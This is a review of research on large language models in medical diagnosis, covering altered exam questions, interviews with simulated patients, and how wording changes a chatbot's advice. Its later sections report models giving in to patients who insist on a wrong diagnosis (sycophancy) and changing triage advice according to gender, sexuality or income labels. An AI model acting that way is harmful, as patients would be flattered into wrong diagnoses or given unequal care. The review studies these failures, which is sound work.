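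The image swap comes closest to testing reasoning, because a model that reads the picture should change its answer when the picture changes. GPT-5 lost 31.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33.3. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may be harder to read than the originals, so habit may not explain all of the loss. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, but that is a difference of only ten questions on a task where it was partly guessing, and reordering raised its score when it could see the image.

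Gu and colleagues also found that newer models do modestly better than older ones under these stricter conditions. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

Ordinary benchmarks contain similar faults by accident. A physician who reviewed MedQA for Warner and colleagues found questions that refer to a missing photograph or electrocardiogram. One asks what else a doctor is likely to find in a young woman who is embarrassed about her nails, but the picture of her nails is missing. A model can only answer such a question correctly by guessing or from memory, yet it still receives full credit.

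### Whether the altered questions are fair

One objection is that these tests measure how models handle unusual questions, not unusual patients. Kim and colleagues accept part of this. They say that their questions are unlikely to come up in practice, and that expert review confirmed the medical content but did not show that the questions measure fixation.

The answer format alone can also cause failures. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same description of a severe asthma attack, 25 times in each of two formats. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose one of four letters, it never picked the emergency department, and an examiner who saw only those answers would have concluded that it did not recognise a dangerous attack. When it could reply in its own words, it recommended emergency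 care all 25 times. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times out of 25 when choosing a letter and all 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The effect was specific to that case, so it does not explain the other results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that removing the fixed answer format barely changed accuracy across 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study (80.6% without it and 81.4% with it). Small changes of tone or spelling are a separate problem, because they change neither the facts nor the correct answer.

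A more serious gap is that none of these studies measured how much the same changes would lower doctors' scores. If doctors also lost 20 points when the right option was removed, the models' losses would be little evidence of a difference between models and doctors. Doctors did take mARC-QA and several of the script concordance sets, so their scores can be compared directly with the models'. But neither test includes an unaltered version of each question, so the scores do not show how much doctors lose when a familiar question changes.

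Ordinary questions can reward poor reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* compared models' written explanations with experts'. It found a correct answer based on flawed reasoning, and a wrong answer from Llama 3.3 70B with partly correct reasoning.

The altered questions are good evidence that familiar patterns contribute to models' high scores, though how much they contribute is much less certain. Each test has a different flaw, so unfamiliar answer options cannot explain the failures on altered patient histories, and near-ties between diagnoses cannot explain the effect of removing a correct option. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) argues that models fail at structured clinical inference even when they have the relevant knowledge, and that making them larger will not be enough to fix this. The first claim fits the results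 on mARC-QA, which requires little knowledge. The second is harder to assess, because reasoning models have improved both by growing larger and by working through problems at greater length.

### Rare diseases and unusual presentations

Real patients can pose the same problem as an altered question, but rarity alone does not make a case unfamiliar to a model. Doctors publish reports of rare diseases because they are rare, so a disease that a family doctor never sees may appear many times in a model's training text. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how users perceive AI-assisted diagnosis, reports that GPT models did relatively well on rare heart conditions and suggests that they had probably encountered similar cases before. The puzzling conference cases that o1-preview solved support the same point, as do the 1,000 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine that Ravenda, Cesarini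 and colleagues (2026) gave to current models in *Hx2Dx*. Those 1,000 cases included both rare diseases and atypical presentations, and the researchers conclude that models reason well once they have the relevant data.

A common disease in an unusual form may be more dangerous, because the symptoms strongly suggest another diagnosis. In the paired cases by Chen and colleagues, models were especially likely to stick with the wrong diagnosis for pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which can look like more common complaints such as flu or anxiety. The pattern held across different kinds of models, including those built for reasoning. There was a similar contrast between classic and still-developing emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test.

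The usual treatment for one problem can be hazardous because of another, much as in the questions that Kim and colleagues wrote. *Do I Trust the AI?* describes a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, for whom a model suggested a large infusion of fluid. Fluids are a standard response when dehydration has damaged the kidneys, but a failing heart may be unable to pump the extra volume.

Doctors make these mistakes too, for instance when a bleed around the brain causes only vague symptoms. Both doctors and models are somewhat less likely to make them on a written case, because it usually includes the finding that eventually revealed the diagnosis.

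## Diagnosis when the model must ask for the facts

In a conversation, the model has to ask for the finding that points to the diagnosis, so it must identify the question as possibly relevant before it has the answer.

### Ask, test or commit

At each step, a diagnostician can ask the patient another question, order an examination or test, or commit to a diagnosis and stop. The most useful questions are those whose answers would change the ranking of the possible diseases.

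Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the student's opening message about an awful headache, and 10 of them have a bleed. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If 7 of those 10 have nausea, and so do 495 of the other 990, a "yes" to a question about nausea raises the chance of a bleed from 1% to only 1.4%. If 9 of the 10 say the pain peaked within a minute, but only 50 of the others do, a "yes" to that question raises the chance to about 15% (9 in 59), and a "no" lowers it to about 0.1% (1 in 941). Both questions are medically sensible, but the answer to the first barely changes the model's estimate.

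Doctors name two common errors in this process. Premature closure is committing to a diagnosis before obtaining the findings that would have settled it. Anchoring is holding on to an early suspicion and looking only for evidence that supports it.

### A thousand cases, each reduced to one sentence

The most detailed measurement of what models lose in this process is Hx2Dx, which Ravenda and colleagues built from their 1,000 New England Journal of Medicine cases and published in November 2026. The cases date from 1992 to June 2026. The researchers left out patients who could not speak for themselves, such as those in a coma, and divided each of the remaining case reports into three parts:

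- the reference diagnosis
- a script of what the patient could plausibly report, such as symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history
- a registry of every examination and test that the original doctors carried out, with the real results, including scans and other images

The model under test starts with a single sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. It can then question a simulated patient, a second language model that answers only what it is asked, briefly and in everyday language. The model under test can also request tests. It gets the real result if the original doctors did the test, and otherwise is told that the test is unavailable. After 50 questions and requests, it must give a final diagnosis.

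Another language model grades the answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. A partly correct answer names the right category or mechanism of disease but not the specific diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues count it as a success because the exact diagnosis is often a subtype that only a late test can establish, and the patient would still be referred to the right specialist.

Each case also has a static version, in which the model receives the referral, the whole script and the whole registry at once. The table gives each model's gathering loss between the two versions. The last column comes from another experiment, in which each model diagnosed cases from interviews that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted.

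| Model | Complete file | Own interview | Gathering loss (points) | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
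| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

All seven models lost accuracy, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points, and none of the losses is plausibly due to chance. The weaker models lost about as many points as the others but started from lower scores, so they lost a larger share of their successful diagnoses. Llama 4 Scout and Ministral 8B lost about three-fifths of theirs, while GLM 5.3 Flash lost about a third.

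The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing from a complete file but came third when it had to collect the facts itself. If a hospital had used scores on written cases to choose one of these seven models to interview patients before they see a doctor, it would not have picked the best one.

### Giving every model the same interview

A low score in conversation could mean that a model failed to obtain the important facts, or that it obtained them and drew the wrong conclusion. To separate these explanations, Ravenda and colleagues removed the final diagnoses from the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the most successful interviewer. They then presented each transcript to the other models as if those models had asked the questions and ordered the tests themselves, and asked them only to name the disease.

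GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 839 of the 1,000 cases with the complete file, 474 with its own interviews, and 563 with GLM's interviews. It did the reasoning in both interview conditions, so the gain of 89 cases must come from replacing its questions and tests with GLM's. It also did at least as well with GLM's transcripts as GLM had (56.3% against 54.4%, a difference that could easily be chance). GPT-6 Luna therefore placed third in conversation because of how it gathered evidence, not because its reasoning was weaker.

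The weakest models gained the most. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, recovering about 70% of what it had lost by having to ask for the facts. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 to 11.4 points.

For GPT-6 Luna, however, better interviews recovered only about a quarter of the loss, leaving its score 27.6 points lower than with complete files. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that even the best interviewer missed important evidence. That very likely explains part of the gap, since GLM's own accuracy was 25.3 points lower in conversation than with complete files.

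But the transcripts differ from the files in other ways. The files are organised under headings, while the facts in a transcript are scattered over as many as 50 exchanges. The transcripts also included GLM's questions, which showed what diseases it suspected, and its written interpretations of scans and other images, some of which may have been wrong. Any of these differences could have misled the next model. Giving GPT-6 Luna an organised summary of GLM's findings would show how much the layout matters.

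The experiment also does not separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of ordering tests. GLM requested far more tests than any other model, so its advantage may come as much from ordering the right scan or biopsy as from skilful questioning. A test in Hx2Dx uses only one of the model's 50 turns, but hospital tests cost money, take time and sometimes cause pain or harm, so a doctor could copy GLM's approach only to a point.

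### How much the size of the loss depends on the design

Several features of Hx2Dx affect the size of the gathering loss, and some probably make it larger than it would be in a clinic.

The complete files contain every test the original doctors performed, and Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that some of these point to the diagnosis by themselves. A model given a biopsy report that describes a particular cancer hardly needs to reason. Knowing when to order a biopsy is part of diagnosis, so it is fair to count a failure to order one against the model. But part of the loss then comes from having to work out an answer that the complete file supplies, and that part would be large for a doctor too. No doctors took part, so nobody knows how much worse they would do on these cases if they had to gather the facts themselves.

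Memorisation could also raise the static score more than the conversational one. Many of the cases have been in print for decades, and a model that read one during training would recognise it more easily from the full file than from a one-sentence referral. Comparing old cases with new ones would help to show whether this happened.

The simulated patient is also unusually terse. Ravenda and colleagues designed it this way because a talkative patient would recite most of the script in reply to an open question, and a model could then succeed without asking anything useful. The simulated patient in *MedKGEval* (Yu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead volunteers one or two symptoms in each round until none are left. Many real patients would mention a worrying symptom without being asked, which would reduce the loss. Unlike the Hx2Dx patient, though, some forget things or misunderstand the question,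 which would increase it.

Counting partly correct answers as successes raises the conversational scores. GPT-6 Luna named the exact disease in 27.6% of its interviews, and GLM did so in 36.6%. When only exact answers count, the order of the four best models stays the same, but the three weakest fall below 8% because most of their successes were only partly correct.

Finally, most of the models are smaller or faster versions rather than their makers' strongest. Larger models might ask better questions, but greater ability alone may not be enough, since the model that reasoned best from complete files had the largest gathering loss. That is weak evidence about how the leading models would do, though, because only seven models were tested.

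### Earlier measurements

Older models also lost accuracy when they had to gather the facts themselves. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used a method called CRAFT-MD to turn 2,000 vignettes, most of them from MedQA, into conversations with a simulated patient. They also gave the models two intermediate versions of each case. In one, the model answered from the patient's opening description alone. In the other, it answered from the finished conversation, which software had rewritten as a single paragraph without adding facts. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

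| What GPT-4 received | With four answer options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own conversation, rewritten as a paragraph | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Its own conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Asking questions doubled GPT-4's accuracy when it had no answer options, but still left it far below its score on the vignettes. Rewriting the conversation as a paragraph recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points lost when there were options, and almost nothing when there were none. If newer models behave similarly, the scattering of facts across a transcript explains only a small part of GPT-6 Luna's remaining loss.

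The conversations also used mostly everyday words instead of medical language. The simulated patient used technical terms in about 7% of conversations, while every vignette contained them. Some of the loss may therefore come from translating a patient's description into medical concepts.

Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations, 45 from each of four models. They judged that GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations, but that the facts pointed to a single most likely diagnosis in only 53%. They also found that some of the published vignettes fit several diseases without the answer options, so the scores without options may be less reliable.

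*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models ask for missing information. It gave them multiple-choice questions with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The models always answered immediately unless they were explicitly given the option to ask for more. Even with that option, they asked nothing in most cases, and their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer immediately.

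The chance to ask questions made the models less accurate, partly because they handled the answers badly. GPT-3.5 scored 45.6% on the MedQA cases when it answered immediately and 42.2% when it could ask questions first. Many of its questions were repetitive or about things the patient's record did not cover. When Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, the same model scored 47.9%. It had obtained useful facts but could not use them well in the form of a conversation.

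Accuracy improved further when the researchers made the model rate its confidence on a five-point scale, explain the rating, and keep asking questions until the rating was high enough. This closed about half of the accuracy gap between answering from the opening facts and answering from the whole record. Much of the early models' difficulty was therefore in recognising that they had too little information.

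Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used hospital records instead of examination questions. The 2,400 patients had come to the Beth Israel Deaconess emergency department with abdominal pain, and each had one of four common conditions, such as appendicitis. The model received the patient's account of the illness and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans itself. It did not interview the patient, so this setting measures only the choice of tests.

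| Model | All results provided | Model requests the results | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |

The losses are smaller than those in Hx2Dx, probably because the models were given the patient's own account without having to ask for it and had only four diseases to tell apart. Four hospital doctors who diagnosed 80 of the patients from complete information did much better than the models. The three younger doctors averaged about 88%, and the most senior averaged 92.5%.

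The complete file does not always show the best a model can do, because these models often did better with fewer results. Llama 2 Chat, for example, diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder more accurately from the patient's account and the scan reports alone than from the complete file. A model that is easily distracted will do worse on a complete file, so its gathering loss will look smaller than it should. The models in this study were weak even for their time, because privacy rules prevented Hager and colleagues from sending the records to OpenAI or Google. The models often could not tell whether a laboratory value was above or below the normal range printed next to it. Their accuracy is a poor guide to how current models perform, but testing on the complete file will still understate the best performance of any model that handles long records badly.

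### Premature closure and anchoring

The models that Hager and colleagues tested often made diagnoses before gathering the necessary information. All the relevant guidelines treat a physical examination as essential, but WizardLM requested one for only 64% of patients. OASST ordered the enzyme tests needed to recognise pancreatitis for 56.5% of the patients who had it, and correctly diagnosed 44.1% of those patients.

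Stopping too early is a poor explanation for the losses in Hx2Dx. GPT-6 Luna lost 36.5 points even though it used nearly all of its 50 turns. Gemma 3 27B also used nearly all of its turns but was right about half as often as GPT-6 Luna. For most models, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than successful ones and included about one more test. Ravenda and colleagues infer that the quality of the questions matters more than their number. The interview lengths alone don't prove this, because a difficult case can both prolong an interview and make an error more likely. The difference in accuracy between GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B is better evidence.

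Anchoring could still explain some of the failures, since a model can spend 50 turns on the wrong disease. Ravenda and colleagues mention this possibility but do not count how often it happened. To count cases of anchoring, researchers need a definition of it that software can apply to thousands of conversations.

In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect anchoring and premature closure from the questions a model asks. They link each symptom in a case to a standard medical vocabulary, so that software can identify the diseases a model's questions relate to. A model has anchored if the symptoms it asked about all belong to a single, incorrect diagnosis. It has closed prematurely if it commits to a diagnosis before asking about enough of the symptoms expected in the patient's actual disease. Symptoms that always occur in that disease count fully, and very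 rare ones count a tenth as much.

In their example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. One model asks about a tender scalp, pain when chewing and changes in vision, and identifies the disease. Another works from the hypothesis of an ordinary headache and asks about stress, screen time, water intake and family history. None of the answers to those questions could have revealed the arteritis, although each question is reasonable and a reader of the transcript might think the interview was thorough.

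Chouayfati and colleagues would also withhold credit from a model that names the right disease without asking enough questions. This rule guards against lucky guesses, although it might penalise an expert who recognises a disease after two well-chosen questions. They have published the cases and the scoring method but left the comparison of models to later work.

### Training that rewards answers

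Li et al. and Ravenda et al. give much the same explanation for why a model that reasons well would ask poor questions. Developers mostly train models on problems that already contain the necessary information, and reward them for the correct final answer. The models therefore get far more practice at drawing conclusions than at noticing what is missing, and may even be rewarded for answering an incomplete question with a plausible guess.

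This account fits the finding that early models answered at once unless given another option. It also fits the finding that GPT-6 Luna was much better at reasoning from complete files than at interviewing. But neither study changed how a model was trained, so neither tests the explanation directly.

Researchers have since started to train questioning as a skill of its own. *ALFA* (2025) checks whether such training works by replacing only the part of the MediQ system that writes the questions. It keeps the parts that decide when to stop asking and what to answer fixed, so any change in accuracy must come from the questions.

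Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Chat*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on conversations generated from real hospital notes. The model first imitated these conversations. It then interviewed simulated patients and learned from the interviews that led to a correct diagnosis and uncovered the most facts. Finally, it learned to prefer better questions over worse ones at each step of an interview.

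The scoring in that last stage addresses the imbalance. A question earns a point if it uncovers a new relevant finding. The score for the final diagnosis is based on how high the correct disease ranks on the model's list, and is then multiplied by the share of relevant findings the model uncovered. A model that ranks the right disease first after uncovering 20% of the findings therefore earns a quarter as much for its diagnosis as one that does so after uncovering 80%.

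| Model | Relevant findings uncovered | Correct disease ranked first | Average length (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 15.7% | 38.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 46.2% | 70.0% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 49.0% | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.5% | 51.4% | 31.9 |

The trained model overtook much larger ones and needed fewer turns. This supports the idea that poor questioning comes from training and is not a fixed limit of language models. However, the comparison favors the small model, because Zhou and colleagues trained and tested it on the same ten conditions, with notes from the same hospital. It had therefore learned which questions distinguish those ten, while GPT-4o and Gemini had no such preparation. The results do not show whether the skill would carry over to other diseases. Even after training, the model missed more than half of the findings the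 hospital's doctors had recorded.

### Why Google's AMIE did better

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result for an AI interviewer. The study compared AMIE, a Google system built for diagnostic conversations, with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played 159 patients, each of whom consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists then judged the two lists of diagnoses for each patient.

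AMIE was more accurate than the physicians, whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis on each list or up to the first ten. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE is based on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, so progress in the underlying models can't explain the difference between this result and Hx2Dx's.

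Ravenda and colleagues compare a model that interviews a patient with the same model reading a complete file, while Tu and colleagues compare an AI interviewer with human ones. A system could lose 30 points when it has to gather the facts itself and still beat physicians who lose 40.

Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose the patients from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It was about as accurate as it was with its own consultations, and more accurate than the physicians in both cases. AMIE was therefore roughly as good as the physicians at obtaining the facts, and better at drawing conclusions from them. On this last point the study agrees with Hx2Dx, which also found that models reason well once they have the information.

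The cases also differ. In the AMIE study, both AMIE and the physicians usually had enough information for an accurate list of diagnoses within the first ten turns, which suggests that a short conversation revealed most of the important facts. The journal cases in Hx2Dx are often rare or unusual, and many depend on a biopsy or scan that the model must choose to order.

AMIE had also learned to interview patients. Its training included about 89,000 transcripts of real medical visits, along with simulated consultations in which copies of the model played the doctor and the patient. Another copy, which knew the correct diagnosis, criticised the copy playing the doctor, which then tried again. Before each reply, AMIE summarises what the patient has said, lists the possible diagnoses and notes which facts are still missing. This routine resembles the confidence check that helped the models in MediQ.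 None of the general-purpose models in Hx2Dx had training or instructions designed so closely around the task.

The physicians were unused to consulting by live text chat, could not see or hear the patients, and had only two practice sessions. This probably lowered their ratings for empathy and communication more than their diagnostic accuracy, but it may have affected both. Nearly all the patients had a disease to find, whereas much of primary care is establishing that nothing serious is wrong. Only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no new condition of concern, too few to show how well AMIE would reassure healthy people.

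Google has since tried AMIE with real patients, who may describe their symptoms less helpfully than these actors. The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, so they understood why a doctor was asking a question. In separate simulations with a language model as the patient, AMIE handled many personalities well but was less accurate when the patient had poor English.

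## How the wording of a patient's message changes the advice

AMIE was less accurate when a simulated patient had poor English, so a model's conclusions may depend on how patients write as well as on what they report. To test this, researchers keep the clinical facts in a patient's message the same, change something else, such as the spelling or the patient's sex, and count how often the advice changes.

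### Counting the changes that happen anyway

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get different advice. Suppose a model tells the student with the sudden headache to go to an emergency department in 90% of attempts and to wait in the other 10%. If she sends the same message twice, the two answers will differ 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9).

Suppose she adds typing errors. If they have no effect, the advice for the two versions will still differ 18% of the time. If they lower the chance of correct advice to 80%, the advice will differ 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), so the errors account for only 8 of those 26 percentage points.

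In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how large this baseline can be. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it doesn't. Because the evidence was the same, the conclusions should have matched. Answers to the two opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, but answers to the same question asked twice agreed only 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore chance, and the change in wording added about 4 percentage points. In four-turn conversations, where the user kept pressing the same view, it added almost 8.

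Comparing disagreement rates with the baseline can miss an effect of wording. If a model is evenly split between two recommendations for the original message, two answers to that message will disagree half the time. An answer to the original and an answer to a reworded version will also disagree half the time, even if the new wording makes one recommendation far more likely. Researchers should therefore also report which way the advice moved.

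### Typing errors, tone and gender

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which is specialised for medicine. It used 61 messages to cancer specialists, each with GPT-4's summary of the patient's record, and 147 health questions from Reddit. It excluded cases that depended on the patient's sex, such as ovarian cancer.

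The researchers altered each message in nine ways. Simple software added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalisation. A small language model swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more uncertain or more "colorful". In one example, a melanoma patient reports a rash on her arms and legs. The uncertain version begins "I think I've developed a rash", and the colourful one begins "Oh god".

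Each model answered every version three times. Another model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice changed between the original message and an altered version than between repeated answers to the original.

| Alteration | Home care: any change | Home care: change towards staying at home | Visit: any change | Visit: change towards no visit |
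|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

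Every figure except the 1.0 for typing errors is too large to be due to chance. The table only partly supports the finding the study became known for, that such alterations push patients towards managing at home. Across the nine rows, about half of the extra changes in advice on home care were towards staying at home, as would be expected if the alterations only made the advice less consistent. The evidence on visits is stronger. In seven rows, changes towards no visit rose by more than total changes did, so changes towards a visit must have become rarer.

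Some of the reductions in care were wrong when judged against clinicians' answers, which were available for most messages. Wrong advice to stay at home rose by 5.9 points when messages had a colourful tone and by 4.6 points when they were in lower case. Gourabathina and colleagues found no overall change in accuracy, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed these errors.

Under most alterations to the messages, the models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women not to go. When the messages contained extra spaces, the error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women. The advice about home care varied more for men, but the models still wrongly told more women to stay at home. The women and men were different patients, so some of the gap may come from differences in their illnesses.

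The researchers also removed all signs of gender and asked the models to guess it. The best model was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, yet the advice differed between patients the models guessed were men and those they guessed were women. This difference may not be bias, because a model could base its guess on the type of illness, which would also affect its advice.

Finally, the researchers measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 examination-style cases, using all the alterations except the two changes of tone. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on average when the models read the case and by 7.6 when they learned about it over several turns of conversation. These two figures are practically the same, although Gourabathina and colleagues write that conversation amplifies the problem.

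### Which alterations should make a difference

Extra spaces and capital letters contain no information about a patient's illness, and typing errors almost never do (a stroke can occasionally garble someone's typing). A model that changes its advice because of them is making a mistake, so these results are the most secure. However, all four models are now old, and the later studies of altered messages described below did not repeat the spelling and spacing tests on newer models.

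Hesitant or dramatic wording carries a little information. "Oh god" may mean that a rash is frightening or painful, and "I think" may mean that it is faint. In the ChatGPT Health test, the advice also shifted when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. A doctor might reasonably give that opinion some weight too, but it would be a mistake to let it outweigh a danger sign. Of the alterations in the table, changes of tone had the largest effect on home-care advice, but they are also the ones for which it is easiest to defend giving somewhat different advice.

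A patient's sex should change the advice for some diseases. Gourabathina and colleagues removed the obvious cases, but sex also affects how likely many other conditions are. Burning when passing urine, for example, is usually a simple infection in a young woman but is more likely to need investigation in a young man. Some of the changes in advice after a gender swap may therefore be correct, so the gender-swap result is less secure than the one for spacing.

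### Labels for race, income and sexuality

Other researchers keep the patient's words the same and add a label such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income" to the case. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

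Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), using 500 cases and adding an unlabelled version of each as a control. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o overall. It recommended mental health screening in every case that carried one of several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of comparable cases.

Some labels are relevant to care. A doctor may admit a homeless patient but send home a housed patient with the same condition, because rest and follow-up are harder to arrange without housing. Rates of depression also differ between groups, but that can't justify screening everyone with a given label regardless of why they came to the emergency department. Income is no reason to order a scan, so relevance to care doesn't explain the finding about income and scans either.

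The direction of these differences depends on the model and the task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen more often suggested transferring uninsured patients and judged that women needed less pain medication.

### Patients who suggest the wrong diagnosis

Many patients arrive with a theory about what is wrong. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond when that theory is false. They rewrote 1,391 written cases in the first person and asked each model for five ranked diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis three times without reporting any new symptoms. Researchers call a model's tendency to give in to such pressure "sycophancy".

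On average, the models moved the diagnosis the patient named to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative to the right one. Two models from 2026 did much better, with Claude Sonnet 5 adopting the plausible alternative in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named a disease that the researchers had made up, Gemma 3 27B adopted it in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

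How often models gave in also depended on the patient's manner. They gave in most often (43.0%) to a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. This case is difficult because some people with rare diseases have been dismissed this way, but that history is little help in identifying which disease they have.

In the study's two controls, the patient either asked a neutral follow-up question or expressed doubt without naming a disease. Doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. The neutral question changed it much less often for most models, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect. An expression of doubt contains no medical information, so the models were responding to a medically irrelevant change in the conversation.

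Loss of accuracy is a better measure of harm than how often a model changes its diagnosis, because the first diagnosis may have been wrong. On the cases from MedQA, pressure towards a plausible alternative lowered every model's accuracy by between 11.3 and 31.9 points, with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna losing about 12 each. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to people who use it.

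Models seem to give in less often on questions of fact. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models and 500 medical questions. The models gave in 7.0% of the time when a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, and 2.5% of the time when the false claim came in the user's first message. These rates are probably lower than those of Manoranjan and colleagues for several reasons, including that the models faced one challenge instead of three. A well-established fact is also easier to defend than a diagnosis based on an incomplete account.

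The odds that a model gave in to a challenge were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. The supposed physician was always wrong in these tests, though it is otherwise reasonable to trust a doctor more. Citing invented sources made models more likely to accept a false claim in the first message but less likely to accept one made later as a challenge. Ping and colleagues found that the models examined such sources more closely in their written reasoning when the sources appeared in a challenge.

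### Plain language and other languages

Plain wording did little harm in the one direct test. When Yun and colleagues replaced medical terms with everyday ones, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma", answers to repeated questions were about as consistent as before. But every model was given the relevant trial summaries. A chatbot that has to search for evidence using the patient's own words might do worse.

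There is less evidence about other languages. Nkansah and colleagues cite a study that gave models the same cases in Polish and English. Some models did worse in Polish, while others did about equally well in both. In their own test, four leading models from 2026 each interviewed simulated patients in Polish across 150 invented primary-care cases. The models' first diagnosis was right in 66.7% to 78.7% of cases, compared with 57.0% for Polish physicians. The test had no English version, so it cannot show whether the models would have done better in English, but they were clearly usable in Polish.

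Dialect and non-native English remain largely untested. Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors to represent people with limited English, among others. Random wrong letters imitate these people's writing poorly, because learners are more likely to choose the wrong word or tense, which can change the meaning.

### Whether doctors change their advice too

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students and reported that changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students. Its measure, mutual information, is how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. This measure is seriously flawed here because the models almost never recommended home care, and a model that always gives the same answer scores zero even though its advice never changes.

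*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a better measure and compared models with ten qualified physicians. Three physicians read each version of a case, and their majority answer to the original version served as the reference. Some models, but not all, were far more sensitive than the physicians to changing or removing the patient's gender. Accuracy fell by about 2 points for both the physicians and Llama 3.3 70B, 3.4 for GPT-4o, 10.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 15.0 for a small DeepSeek model.

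The researchers then repeated the comparison separately for each question and each alteration, keeping only cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for the original and altered versions. On average, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and the DeepSeek model 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. This shows that the models changed their advice when the physicians saw no reason to. However, the comparison favors the physicians because the researchers selected the cases for the physicians' consistency.

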